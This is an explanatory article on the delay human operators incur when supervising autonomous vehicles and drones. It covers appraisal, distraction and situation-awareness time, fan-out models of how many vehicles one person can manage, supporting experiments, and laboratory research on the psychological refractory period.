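# Operator delay in supervising autonomous vehicles: serial cognition, appraisal, situation awareness and distraction

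## What happens between a vehicle's problem and the operator's command

Operator delay is the time a person supervising autonomous vehicles needs to deal with a problem that a vehicle cannot solve alone. Robotaxis, delivery robots and drones mostly run without anyone steering them, but occasionally one needs help. An operator, often many kilometres away, then has to notice the problem, work out what is wrong and send an instruction. If this takes too long, the instruction no longer helps. The delay also limits how many vehicles one person can supervise, which is why researchers who wanted one operator to manage several uncrewed military aircraft studied it well before driverless taxis carried passengers.

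### Supervising instead of driving

Someone driving a vehicle by remote control steers and brakes through a video link and can do little else. In supervisory control, a person instead sets goals for automated systems, monitors them and intervenes when needed. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes an operator who intermittently receives feedback from a computer and gives it commands, while the computer runs the machine.

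Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, describe supervisory control as two loops. In the lower loop, the robot continuously senses its surroundings and acts on them. The upper loop connects the robot with the human. An operator with several robots can close the upper loop for one only by neglecting the others. In remote driving, the upper loop is always closed. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, express this difference as the fraction of a person's time that one robot takes up. For a remotely driven robot, the fraction is close to 1 because the operator cannot leave it alone for long.

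Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, list five supervisor roles that originated with the engineer Thomas Sheridan: planning, teaching the automation what to do, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the outcome. Operator delay arises as the supervisor moves from monitoring to intervening.

The effect of an operator's delay depends on whether the software needs approval before it acts. Under management by consent, the software proposes an action and waits for the operator to approve it, so a late answer keeps the vehicle waiting. Under management by exception, the software announces an action and carries it out unless the operator vetoes it in time, so a late answer lets the action go ahead. Delay has these opposite effects even though the two modes are adjacent (levels 5 and 6) on the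 ten-level scale of automation that Chen and colleagues reproduce.

Crews typically left the Patriot air-defence missile system in its automatic mode, which gave them roughly 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision. Cummings and colleagues consider that too short to sort out the false radar targets the system was known to produce, or to check by other means whether an aircraft is friendly. They link problems in the automatic mode to two incidents in March and April 2003, when Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18.

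Engineers often call the first arrangement "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop", though usage is loose. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) uses the terms more broadly, for the shift of drivers, pilots and firefighters from doing one task themselves to monitoring automated ones. Problems can surprise the operator in either arrangement, because a vehicle may fail to detect that anything is wrong and so not propose or announce anything.

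### One incident on a timeline

Suppose roadworks close a pavement and a delivery robot stops at the barrier while its operator is guiding a second robot across a car park. The times in the table are invented to show how the parts of the delay fit together.

| Seconds after onset | What happens | How the time since the previous row divides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The robot stops at the barrier | – |
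| 12 | The operator, still guiding the other robot, sees the alert | 5 s appraisal, 7 s distraction |
| 40 | The operator finishes with the other robot and turns to this one | 28 s distraction |
| 66 | The operator understands the situation, after answering a colleague's question | 20 s situation awareness, 6 s distraction |
| 76 | The operator chooses a detour and sends it | 10 s command |
| 90 | The robot is moving along the detour | Recovery, after the command |

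The problem's onset is easy to time here because the robot stops. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) distinguishes such discrete events, which include engine failures, from slow degradation, such as a navigation system drifting. With slow degradation, the problem starts when performance falls below an acceptable level, and no single event marks that moment for the operator.

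The operator in the example knows about the robot from second 12 but does nothing for it until second 40, which is a normal delay. Cummings and Mitchell treat people as serial processors, who can switch quickly between complex problems but solve only one at a time. Psychologists attribute this limit to a central bottleneck, a stage of thought between perceiving and acting that appears to handle one task at a time.

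Once the operator understands the blockage, they still have to choose a response. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) lists the options for people supervising several small drones: fly lower and slower, track a detected person, return home, re-plan the path, request control, or do nothing. Doing nothing is also a decision, but its delay is hard to measure because there is no command to time.

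Total response latency is the time from the onset of a vehicle's problem to the operator's corrective command, so here it ends at second 76. The delay lasts longer for the customer waiting for the parcel, because a vehicle seldom returns to acceptable performance as soon as the operator sends a command. Recovery time depends more on the vehicle and the street than on the operator.

### The latency equation and its counting rule

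Four parts make up the total:

**total response latency = appraisal time + distraction time + situation awareness time + command time**

Appraisal time is the time an operator with no other task takes to notice that a vehicle needs attention. Situation awareness time runs from when the operator turns to a vehicle until they understand its situation well enough to decide. Command time is the time they then take to choose a response and issue it. Distraction time is the delay added by competing demands, whether from other vehicles, other duties or something unrelated to the job. In the example, the sum is 5 + 41 + 20 + 10 = 76 seconds. Of the 41 seconds of distraction time, 35 are queue wait, the time a vehicle waits while the operator helps other vehicles. The colleague's question accounts for the remaining 6.

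The counting rule follows from these definitions. An analyst measures the other three parts with the operator free of competing tasks, and books every additional second as distraction time. Put as a subtraction:

**distraction time = latency with competing demands − latency for the same problem without them**

Without such a rule, it is easy to count seconds twice. Someone could log 12 seconds for noticing the blocked robot and 40 seconds of waiting for the operator, even though the 40 seconds already include the 12. Adding the 26 and 10 seconds that came afterwards would then give a total of 88 seconds for an incident that lasted 76.

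Distraction time is the second term in the equation, but it can occur at any point between the onset of the problem and the operator's command. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) reports an experiment in which people assisted automated vehicles remotely, with a secondary task to vary their mental load. The secondary task made operators take longer to complete the assistance but had no significant effect on how quickly they reacted to the request. A model that counted distraction only before the operator turns to the vehicle would have missed this slowdown. The tasks were simple and well practised, and according to the paper, harder and less familiar ones should increase workload.

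The undisturbed operator is an imperfect baseline, because someone with nothing else to do may be bored. Cummings and Mitchell note that awareness can decline under low workload, through boredom and complacency, as well as under high workload. Cummings and colleagues adapt the Yerkes–Dodson law, an old finding in psychology, to workload. They propose that performance is best at a moderate workload and falls off on either side. A little extra work may therefore make an operator quicker to notice trouble, in which case distraction time would be negative. The subtraction still works, but an operator with no other task is not necessarily as attentive as possible.

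The equation only adds up the parts of the delay. It does not predict how long any part will take, and the parts may depend on one another. For example, an operator who looks at a robot often may notice its problem sooner and also need less time to understand it.

The communication link adds a delay separate from the operator's thinking. Video and sensor data take time to reach the operator, and the command takes time to travel back. An exact account of the time between onset and command would add the first delay to the four human terms, but not the second, which comes after the command. Human and communication delays affect the vehicle in much the same way. Olsen and Goodrich call communication latency analogous to neglect by the operator, and point out that robots built to cope with slow links, for example by travelling between waypoints, also cope better with neglect.

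### Situation awareness and its three levels

An operator who notices an alert knows that something is wrong with the robot but has little idea what to do. The missing knowledge is usually called situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around a vehicle, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. The standard definition comes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who set out three levels in 1995. A NASA presentation explains them as follows.

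- **Level 1, perception**, means detecting the relevant elements. At the roadworks these might be the barrier, a temporary ramp and a lorry with its engine running.
- **Level 2, comprehension**, means working out how those elements bear on the operator's goals. The ramp leads into a marked lane that the robot could use.
- **Level 3, projection**, means anticipating the near future. The lorry is about to reverse across that lane.

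An operator who stops at level 2 sends the robot down the ramp and into the lorry's path. The levels do not always occur in a fixed order, though, as NASA also notes. Someone who heard about the roadworks that morning may start with an expectation that leads them to look for the ramp.

Situation awareness is harder to maintain when supervising a vehicle than when driving one, because a driver builds it continuously. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge responding to transition demands*, a report on the UK government's website, considers the person in a self-driving car who may do something else until the car requests a takeover, and must then suddenly build awareness of the road. A remote operator with several vehicles is arguably worse off, because the street may also be unfamiliar. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*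 (2026) compared people monitoring hazards for different types of autonomous vehicle. Poorer awareness resulted from more demanding situations and operators' weaker understanding, not from a reduced supply of attention. This supports treating situation awareness time separately from distraction time, since an operator can have attention to spare and still be slow to understand.

No one can directly observe when an operator understands a situation well enough to act. Cummings and Mitchell tracked cursor movements and control actions, which showed when a person was working on a particular aircraft but not when that person had regained a correct mental picture of it. The boundary between situation awareness time and command time is therefore imprecise, and many experimenters report the two as a single figure.

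### The same delays under other names

The division into appraisal, distraction and situation awareness is a convenient grouping of known delays, not an established model. Its closest precedent is *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004), which splits interaction time, the time an operator must attend to a vehicle to restore acceptable performance, into four components: monitoring the robots and selecting one, switching context to it, solving its problem, and expressing the command. Olsen and Wood considered expressing the command a minor part of interaction time when one person handles several robots. In their account, most of the work happens in the user's head, where it is difficult to measure.

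Other studies divide the time differently, and one of their terms could be seriously misread. Cummings and Mitchell use "wait time due to loss of situation awareness" for the period when a vehicle needs attention and the operator does not realise it. This is mostly appraisal time. In their experiment with four simulated aircraft, they recorded it only while the operator was doing nothing else, which agrees well with the counting rule. The match is imperfect because heavy workload can also reduce awareness and make an operator slow to notice problems during the next quiet period. Delay with that cause counts as distraction time.

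They call situation awareness time "cognitive reorientation", the time an operator needs to regain the right mental model after recognising a problem. They treat it as part of the interaction and did not measure it separately. Their queue wait is part of distraction time, with a small correction. They start counting as soon as two vehicles need attention at once, so they would presumably log all 40 seconds before the operator turned to the delivery robot. The counting rule, however, first subtracts the 5 seconds an unoccupied operator would have needed to notice the problem.

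| Part of the latency | Cummings and Mitchell | Olsen and Wood | Crandall and Cummings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appraisal time | Most of the wait due to loss of situation awareness | Part of monitoring and selection | Most of the wait due to loss of situation awareness |
| Distraction time | Queue wait, and the rest of the wait above | Monitoring and selection time that other robots add | Queue wait; time to decide which robot to help |
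| Situation awareness time | Cognitive reorientation | Context switching, and some problem solving | Orienting to the robot's situation |
| Command time | The rest of the interaction | The rest of problem solving; command expression | Determining the inputs and expressing them |

Crandall and Cummings help resolve the confusion over "situation awareness" by distinguishing awareness of the whole team of robots from awareness of one particular robot. An operator who lacks team awareness is slow to turn to a vehicle in trouble because they don't know which one it is, while an operator who lacks awareness of the particular robot is slow to help it after turning to it. Better alerts shorten the first delay, and a clearer picture of the vehicle's surroundings shortens the second. A fleet manager who read a long "wait due to loss of situation awareness" as time spent understanding would probably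 pay for a clearer picture when the operators needed better alerts.

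## How operator delay limits the number of vehicles one person can supervise

A fleet manager also has to decide how many vehicles to give each operator. Past experiments offer little guidance because their results vary widely. Cummings and Mitchell list simulator studies in which one person controlled from 1 to 12 aircraft, or from 1 to 8 ground vehicles, depending on how automated the vehicles were. The figure of 12 is for retargetable Tomahawk missiles, which *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) points out need no help with stable flight or landing. Fan-out is an attempt to calculate the upper limit from times that an engineer can measure.

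### Fan-out from two measured times

The simplest model, from Olsen and Goodrich, uses only interaction time (IT) and neglect time (NT). Neglect time is how long an operator can leave a vehicle alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level.

Suppose a vehicle runs alone for 600 seconds and then needs 80 seconds of help. Its full cycle lasts 680 seconds, and the operator spends 80 of them on it. In the same 680 seconds the operator could help 680 ÷ 80 = 8.5 such vehicles. In general:

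**fan-out = (NT + IT) ÷ IT = NT ÷ IT + 1**

The ratio NT ÷ IT is the number of other vehicles an operator can help while the first one runs alone, and the 1 stands for the first vehicle.

This limit assumes that the operator never pauses and that each vehicle needs help exactly when the operator finishes with the previous one. Real vehicles do not need help on such a regular schedule. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance worsened significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. If the operator in the example stayed within 70%, the limit would fall from 8.5 vehicles to about 6.

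The formula also assumes that the vehicles are identical, that each has a separate task, and that the operator helps them one at a time. It does not apply to a swarm of a hundred or more vehicles that an operator commands as a group.

### Adding the time vehicles spend waiting

Cummings and Mitchell objected that simple fan-out leaves out the time a vehicle spends in trouble before the operator turns to it. They added this wait time (WT) to the interaction time:

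**fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1**

If each vehicle in the example waits 120 seconds for help, fan-out is 600 ÷ (80 + 120) + 1 = 4. The limit has fallen by more than half, although the vehicles are as capable as before and the operator works just as fast.

The sum in the brackets, wait time plus interaction time, equals total response latency if the operator attends only to vehicles in trouble and finishes by sending the command. Fan-out then depends on how long a vehicle can run alone (its neglect time) compared with how long it takes to get a command. Saving a second in noticing the problem raises fan-out as much as saving a second in understanding it. To go from four vehicles to five, a designer could cut the latency from 200 to 150 seconds or extend the neglect time from 600 to 800 seconds.

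Treating all waiting alike is a flaw, however. If an operator overlooks a stopped vehicle while doing nothing else, that time is lost, so it makes sense to add it to the interaction time. But when a vehicle waits because the operator is helping another, the formula already includes those seconds as the other vehicle's interaction time, so adding queue wait counts them twice. Cummings and Mitchell intended their result as an upper limit, but double counting can push it below the number of vehicles an operator could manage.

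Waits also grow with the size of the fleet, because more vehicles mean longer queues. A wait measured with four vehicles is therefore probably too short to use in a calculation for eight, but queueing formulas can estimate the increase.

### The experiment with four simulated aircraft

Cummings and Mitchell tried out their formula on 12 people, each of whom supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy enemy air defences. Nine of them were serving or trainee officers and nine had piloting experience, but none had operated military drones. They trained for 90 to 120 minutes and had to reach a minimum standard in a practice mission. Mitchell and colleagues had described the same experiment in more detail in 2005.

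The aircraft followed their planned routes without help. The operator had to hit 19 targets within short time windows, keep the aircraft out of danger areas, answer questions from commanders and change the plan when something unexpected happened, such as a new target appearing or an aircraft failing and having to return to base. Each participant completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven replanning events and one with 13. In the busier session, two or three could occur within a minute.

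Three people used each of four versions of the decision support:

- **Manual:** a table of targets and times.
- **Passive:** the same information as a colour-coded timeline.
- **Active:** the timeline, with future periods of high workload highlighted and recommendations for relieving them.
- **Super-active:** the timeline, with software that armed and fired the weapons under management by exception, allowing 30 seconds for a veto.

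#### How the researchers inferred each wait

Because attention cannot be logged directly, the researchers reconstructed it from other records. Their software logged every mouse click and message, recorded aircraft positions every ten seconds, and took a screenshot about every two minutes. An observer also took notes. The researchers assumed that operators were attending to whichever aircraft they had selected.

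A wait began with an event, such as an aircraft entering a danger area, and ended with the click that fixed the problem. If the operator had selected the aircraft in trouble, the researchers recorded interaction wait. If the operator was busy with another aircraft and then turned quickly to this one, they recorded queue wait. They attributed all other waits to a loss of situation awareness, meaning that the operator had not noticed the problem.

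Cummings and Mitchell describe that last category as time when the operator was not engaged in any other task, but the 2005 rule would also count time when the operator was busy with another task and slow to move on, or had seen the problem and left it for later. The recorded waiting time also included fixed penalties of 30 seconds for a missed target and 45 seconds for a missed check of the damage to a target.

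#### What the waits amounted to

| Type of wait | Mean | Range | Share of waiting with 7 events | Share of waiting with 13 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 81.5 s | 19–299 s | 32% | 17% |
| Queue | 35.0 s | 0–182 s | 5% | 11% |
| Unnoticed problems | 263.7 s | 10–831 s | 63% | 72% |

The interaction shares in the table are what remains after subtracting the other two.

The means are almost certainly totals per 30-minute session, although Cummings and Mitchell's wording could lead a reader to take them as the length of a single wait. Mitchell and colleagues list them with other results for whole sessions, such as the performance score. Multiplying each unrounded mean by 24, the number of sessions, also gives a whole number of seconds: 1,957 for interaction, 840 for the queue and 6,329 for unnoticed problems. Unnoticed problems therefore took up 263.7 seconds of an average session,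 or about 15%. Mitchell and colleagues do not give the average length of a single wait, but they report that unnoticed problems were less frequent than the other waits and lasted many times longer than interactions.

Using data from the busier session, Cummings and Mitchell found that including wait times lowered the predicted number of vehicles one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on the decision support. The smallest drop, 36%, occurred with the super-active version, in which the software did most of the routine work. Operators using that version still failed to notice some problems.

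Sessions with longer unnoticed waits had lower performance scores, with a correlation of −0.89. The correlation was −0.59 for queue wait and a weak −0.26 for interaction wait. The correlation for unnoticed waits is partly a result of the scoring, because a missed target both added 30 seconds of waiting and lowered the operator's score. It is still reasonable to conclude that long unnoticed waits and poor performance were related, but −0.89 probably overstates how closely.

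#### Why recommendations made things worse

In the busier session, the active version produced the longest unnoticed waits, although the researchers had expected the passive and active versions to produce the shortest.

The active version highlighted clashes up to 15 minutes ahead and often recommended postponing a target. Postponement needed approval from a simulated headquarters, and the chance of getting it was 1 − e^(−t/450), where t is the number of seconds left before the deadline. That chance was about 86% for a request made 15 minutes ahead and about 12% for one made a minute ahead. The participants knew that earlier requests had a better chance but did not know the formula, and many kept asking until the last moment. Headquarters took five seconds to answer each request, and resolving one clash sometimes created another.

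Operators with the active version tried to perfect the whole schedule when they needed to deal with the next few minutes. They watched the timeline and neglected the map, where their aircraft were flying through danger areas or circling over the wrong target. Operators with the plain table could not easily see clashes far ahead in the schedule. They postponed a target only when about to miss it, looked back and forth between the two screens, and scored about average.

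This fixation also casts doubt on the label for the largest category of wait. The operators with the active version were working hard on the wrong thing, so under the counting rule, much of their delay was arguably distraction time.

#### What happened to overloaded operators

In the busier session, some operators reached a point where they could no longer keep up. Mitchell and colleagues describe two ways they coped. One operator effectively gave up on one aircraft, leaving it circling for more than seven minutes, and managed at least two of the others well. Another tried to keep all four going and missed targets with every one, then improved dramatically after abandoning one aircraft's remaining targets. An operator who exceeds the limit may therefore neglect one vehicle or do badly with the whole fleet, and fan-out cannot predict which of these will happen.

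Fan-out also does not account for wrong decisions. The super-active version had the shortest total waits and the best scores, but its users sometimes let the software fire at targets that headquarters had already withdrawn. There were eight such errors in the whole experiment, seven of them in the busier session. They appeared more common with the manual and super-active versions, although eight is too few to establish a difference.

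#### How far to trust the result

Each version had only three participants, so one unusual person could change a group's average considerably. Unnoticed waits did not differ significantly across the four versions overall (p = 0.144). The gap between the active and super-active versions in the busier session was significant (p = 0.046), but the researchers chose that comparison after seeing how high the active version's waits were. The evidence for the fixation on the schedule is stronger, because the researchers observed it directly and the request logs are consistent with what they saw.

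The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, to fit a mission of several hours into 30 minutes. This shortened neglect time but did not make people think faster, so the same operators could presumably supervise more aircraft at normal speed. Mitchell and colleagues argue that their task was simpler than a real mission and that the faster pace brought the workload closer to reality. Both points are plausible, so the percentages are more useful than any absolute number of aircraft.

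The aircraft were identical and worked independently. In a mixed fleet, an operator would also have to remember what each type can do. Vehicles that get in each other's way can need help at the same time. The researchers could not measure reorientation separately from the rest of the interaction, so the experiment cannot show how much capacity operators would gain from a clearer picture of each aircraft's situation.

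Mitchell and colleagues concluded that one person can supervise only a limited number of vehicles, however autonomous they become, because someone has to stay aware of what is happening. Their study of 12 people with little practice is not enough to establish such a general conclusion. They expected training and a better interface to reduce unnoticed waits, but thought such waits would remain the largest part of the total.

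### Neglect time depends on the operator too

Crandall and Cummings found that neglect time depends on how many vehicles the operator supervises as well as on the vehicle itself, so an engineer cannot measure it once and reuse the value when the number of vehicles changes.

In one experiment, 12 people used teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a city on a map, which stood in for identifying something on video. After eight minutes the maze "blew up", destroying any robots still inside, and the score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost. The number of objects collected increased with team size up to six robots, but not beyond. Losses were clearly higher with six or eight robots than with two or four. The best team size was therefore between four and six.

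Crandall and Cummings then checked whether simple fan-out would have predicted this. They applied the formula to the data from each team size, and the estimate rose almost in step with the number of robots. Interaction time differed by only 2.34 seconds between teams of two and eight, but neglect time rose steeply. Operators with two robots had time to spare and kept adjusting routes, which cut the neglect periods short. Operators with eight tended to leave each robot alone until it reached its goal, and the goals were further away because the larger teams had to go deeper into the maze.

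Only the measurements from teams of six and eight gave estimates in the right range. A company that tested its operators with two vehicles each would therefore underestimate fan-out and might never try a larger fleet.

The formula that includes waits gave similar estimates whichever team supplied the data, but they were too low, possibly in part because it counted queue wait twice. A consistent underestimate is still useful because a manager can correct it more easily than one that changes with each test.

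Operators of larger teams also became worse at choosing which robot to help next, compared with near-optimal choices found by simulation. Neither formula includes the quality of this choice. Two operators with the same average times could therefore have the same fan-out even if one regularly helped the wrong robot first.

### Simulating the operator and the fleet together

Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, replaced the two averages with a simulation. It uses records of people at work to estimate four things:

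- how a vehicle's state changes while the operator helps it;
- how its state changes while the operator leaves it alone;
- how long the operator takes to turn to the next vehicle;
- which vehicle the operator chooses.

The simulation first draws a switching time from the records and advances every vehicle by that much time. It then selects a vehicle, simulates an interaction with it, leaves it to run alone and repeats the process. Each draw favours recorded moments that resemble the simulated one, with vehicles in similar states at a similar point in the mission. The point in the mission matters when there is a deadline, because operators may behave differently in the last minute.

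Using whole distributions instead of averages also accounts for unusually bad cases. An operator whose interactions average 80 seconds may occasionally need five minutes, and several vehicles may run into trouble during that time.

Crandall and Cummings had tried an earlier version of this approach on the maze data, averaging 10,000 simulated samples for each prediction. The predictions followed the observed trend across team sizes but were slightly pessimistic. They were less accurate for team sizes further from the measured one, especially when the data came from teams of two. The simulation improves on the formulas but still does not account for people behaving differently with larger fleets.

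It also needs detailed records from a system already in use, whereas a designer can calculate fan-out from a few rough estimates. Crandall and colleagues acknowledge that switching time combines the time spent deciding which vehicle to help with the time spent watching the fleet. The difference matters for operator delay, but separating the two would require knowing what the operator intended, which the records don't show.

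### A current estimate of about ten drones

Researchers still use fan-out to choose fleet sizes for experiments. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) built a display for supervising drones that inspect buildings. The operator wears a mixed-reality headset and sees a miniature three-dimensional model of the site, with the drones moving around it. The researchers estimated a fan-out of 10.6 from interaction times and activity times (how long a drone stays active) measured in simulation. They then asked six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, to supervise fleets of 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones for seven minutes each.

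The drones inspected the buildings automatically. Pilots launched them after charging, rerouted them to improve coverage and took manual control if, for example, a drone lost its GPS position. The researchers paused each session three times, hid the display and asked the pilots about the mission and the drones.

| Measure | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
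| Points covered by the whole fleet (calculated) | 198 | 382 | 482 |
| Awareness of drone status and safety (maximum 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (maximum 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload rating (out of 10) | 4.17 | 5.83 | 6.33 |

Output per drone barely changed between 5 and 10 drones and fell by about 16% between 10 and 15. This pattern closely fits a limit of 10.6 drones, but fleets of 15 covered about 90% of the site's 532 inspection points, so some drones may have been running out of nearby work. Total output was still rising at 15 drones.

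Awareness of the drones' status followed a different pattern, with most of the decline coming between 5 and 10 drones, below the estimated limit. A fleet can evidently keep up its output while its supervisor loses track of which drones are in trouble, at least for seven minutes. This is the more worrying result for operator delay. Xu and colleagues report awareness, workload and output but not how long the drones waited for help, so the effect on response latency is unknown.

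With five drones, the pilots had time to reroute individual drones and improve the inspection plan, but with 15, most relied on the automation and stepped in only when there was a problem. One pilot instead placed extra waypoints before take-off to prevent problems later.

Xu and colleagues call their study exploratory because six pilots are too few for firm statistical conclusions. They treat 10.6 drones as an upper bound that depends on reliable automation, and consider 5 to 10 more realistic. In real flights, slow communication links and poor video would lengthen interactions, and drones would probably work alone for shorter periods. Most of the professional pilots considered five realistic. One said that ten would be "pushing it" and that he would supervise 15 only in a simulator.

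## Why people make complex decisions one at a time

The concept of fan-out depends on people solving complex problems one at a time. Most of the evidence that they do comes from laboratory tasks far simpler than rescuing a stranded robot. In a typical task, someone hears a sound or sees a colour and presses the matching key in about a second. People reliably put off one such decision while they make another. Psychologists still disagree about why, and it is uncertain how far the finding applies to problems that take a minute.

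### The refractory period experiment

In the standard experiment, people respond separately to two stimuli presented in quick succession. A participant might hear a tone and name its pitch, then see a letter and press a key. The experimenter varies the gap between the stimuli and asks for both responses as quickly as possible. When the gap is long, people respond to the second stimulus as fast as if it came alone. When it is short, the second response is often several hundred milliseconds late, while the first is almost on time. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period, after the brief interval in which a nerve cell that has just fired cannot fire again.

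The best-known explanation divides each task into perception, a central decision about which response to make, and movement. Perception and movement in one task can overlap with any stage of another, but two central decisions cannot overlap, a limit called the central bottleneck.

Let the clock start with the first stimulus. The person has perceived it by time A1 and chosen a response by A1 + B1. The second stimulus appears after a gap s, so the person has perceived that one by s + A2. The second decision starts at A1 + B1 or s + A2, whichever is later, and the response follows after a further B2 + C2. Response time runs from the second stimulus, so subtracting s gives:

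**RT2 = max(A1 + B1 − s, A2) + B2 + C2**

At short gaps, A1 + B1 − s is larger than A2, so RT2 falls by one millisecond for every millisecond added to the gap, and a graph of RT2 against the gap has a slope of −1. Once the gap reaches A1 + B1 − A2, the second decision no longer has to wait, and the line becomes flat.

Suppose that in both tasks perception takes 150 milliseconds (ms), the decision 400 ms and movement 150 ms. The second response then takes 1,000 ms after a gap of 100 ms, 900 ms after a gap of 200 ms, and 700 ms after any gap of 400 ms or more.

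The equation also predicts that, at short gaps, making the second stimulus slightly harder to see will not delay the response to it. A2 drops out because the person perceives the second stimulus while still busy with the first decision. Pashler and Johnston (1989), in *Chronometric Evidence for Central Postponement in Temporally Overlapping Tasks*, tested this with faint letters. Faintness slowed responses after long gaps and had much less effect after short ones. By the same logic, operators who can read an alert half a second faster will not respond to it any sooner if they are still deciding about another vehicle.

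### How long the central stage lasts

For *Ultrafast fMRI reveals serial queuing of information processing during multitasking*, Yue, Newton and Marois (2025) scanned the brains of 33 young adults and analysed the results of 26. In one task, participants heard one of eight sounds and moved their eyes to the matching one of eight positions. In the other, they saw one of eight colours and pressed a button with the matching finger. The pairings were arbitrary, and each task took just over a second when done alone.

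The second response took 1,607 ms when the gap was 300 ms and 1,072 ms when it was 1,500 ms, which is almost exactly the time for a single task (1,066 ms). With equal perception times, the equation gives this 535 ms difference as B1 − 300, so the central stage (B1) lasts 835 ms. The central decision would then take nearly four-fifths of the response time and leave about 230 ms for perception and movement.

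Any difference in how quickly people perceive a sound and a colour hardly affects the estimate, because Yue and colleagues ran the tasks in both orders. Such a difference would raise the estimate for one order and lower it for the other by the same amount. The estimates are 842 ms when the sound came first and 823 ms when the colour did. However, the first response was 32 ms slower at the short gap. If that slowing arose in the central stage, it also delayed the second task, and the central stage normally takes closer to 800 ms.

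The predicted slope of −1 is harder to find in averaged data. In *Dissociating Task Selection and Response Selection in Dual-Task Contexts*, Hirsch, Koch and Bock (2026) had 44 people judge whether digits were odd or even and whether letters were vowels or consonants, at four gaps.

| Gap between stimuli | First response | Errors in first task | Second response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 1,063 ms | 3.8% | 1,425 ms |
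| 450 ms | 1,011 ms | 6.1% | 1,194 ms |
| 1,000 ms | 975 ms | 6.5% | 964 ms |
| 2,000 ms | 967 ms | 6.0% | 849 ms |

Between the two shortest gaps, RT2 falls by 231 ms while the gap grows by 400 ms, a slope of only −0.58. One likely reason is that the equation describes a single trial, while the averages combine trials where the second decision has to wait with trials where it doesn't. With a gap of 450 ms, the second decision has to wait only when someone is slow with the first.

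Hirsch and colleagues therefore sorted individual trials by the time between the first response and the second stimulus. RT2 rose steeply on trials in which the second stimulus appeared more than about 310 ms before the first response, and it varied much less on the others. A statistical model using this interval explained 71% of the variation in RT2, compared with 8% for the same model using the gap. This comparison overstates the new measure's advantage slightly if people sometimes delay their first response to give both together, but the researchers had told participants not to do this and found few cases of it.

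They conclude that the first task leaves the bottleneck about 300 ms before its response. But the equation suggests that the 310 ms covers both perceiving the second stimulus (A2) and making the first movement (C1), because waiting stops when the second stimulus appears A2 + C1 before the first response. Yue and colleagues' data leave about 230 ms for perception and movement, so the two laboratories' estimates differ by less than a tenth of a second, despite quite different tasks.

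### Where the tasks queue in the brain

Response times give only indirect evidence of a queue, so Yue and colleagues looked for one in brain activity. Their scanner had a 7-tesla magnet, stronger than those in most hospitals, and recorded activity every 199 ms, about ten times as often as usual. They used single-task trials to train software to identify which of the eight sounds or colours a participant was processing from the pattern of brain activity. They then applied the software to each moment of the two-task trials, which let them follow each task separately.

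In the auditory cortex, which processes sound, a sound that came second produced much the same pattern over time as a sound that came alone, even if the participant was still busy with a colour, so perception ran largely in parallel. The one exception was that when a colour closely followed a sound, the sound's pattern appeared slightly early. The researchers suggest this may help to keep the two tasks apart.

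The tasks queued in the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas active in many kinds of demanding task. When the gap between tasks was short, the activity pattern for the first task appeared on time, but the pattern for the second peaked about 700 ms late, roughly matching the 535 ms delay in responses. The second pattern also tended to start later in participants with longer response delays, though the correlation was modest (0.44), and response delay did not correlate with when the pattern peaked.

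The boundary between deciding and moving was less clear than in the equation. On slower trials, activity in the motor areas started at the usual time but peaked later, as in the multiple-demand network. If these areas only carried out finished decisions, their activity should have started later. Yue and colleagues conclude that the motor cortex helps choose the response.

Eye movements contaminated the signals from the visual cortex, and the signals from the area that controls eye movements were too weak to use. The finding that perception runs in parallel is therefore based only on sounds, and the results for motor areas in two-task trials come only from the hand area. The finding of a queue in the multiple-demand network does not depend on signals from either excluded area, but the queue could have several causes.

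### Sharing capacity or taking turns

Tombu and Jolicoeur (2003) proposed in *A Central Capacity Sharing Model of Dual-Task Performance* that people can work on two decisions at once by dividing a limited capacity between them. With half the capacity, a decision progresses at half speed. Their model predicts the same response time for the second decision (RT2) as a strict bottleneck does, as long as the first decision still finishes first. This is because sharing doesn't change the total amount of work, and the second decision ends when all of it is done.

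The models make different predictions about the first response. If the first task keeps a share p of the capacity once the second task arrives, the rest of its decision takes 1/p times as long. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, about 535 ms of the first decision remained when the second task arrived. Equal sharing would have doubled that time, delaying the first response by 535 ms. The actual delay was 32 ms, which corresponds to the first task keeping about 94% of the capacity.

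In Hirsch and colleagues' experiment, the first response was 96 ms slower at the shortest gap than at the longest, possibly because people divided their attention more between the tasks. But they also made fewer errors at the shortest gap, so they may have been slower because they took more care. Experimenters usually specify the order of the responses, which encourages people to give the first task nearly all their attention. The results show that people did the tasks almost one at a time, but don't establish that they have to.

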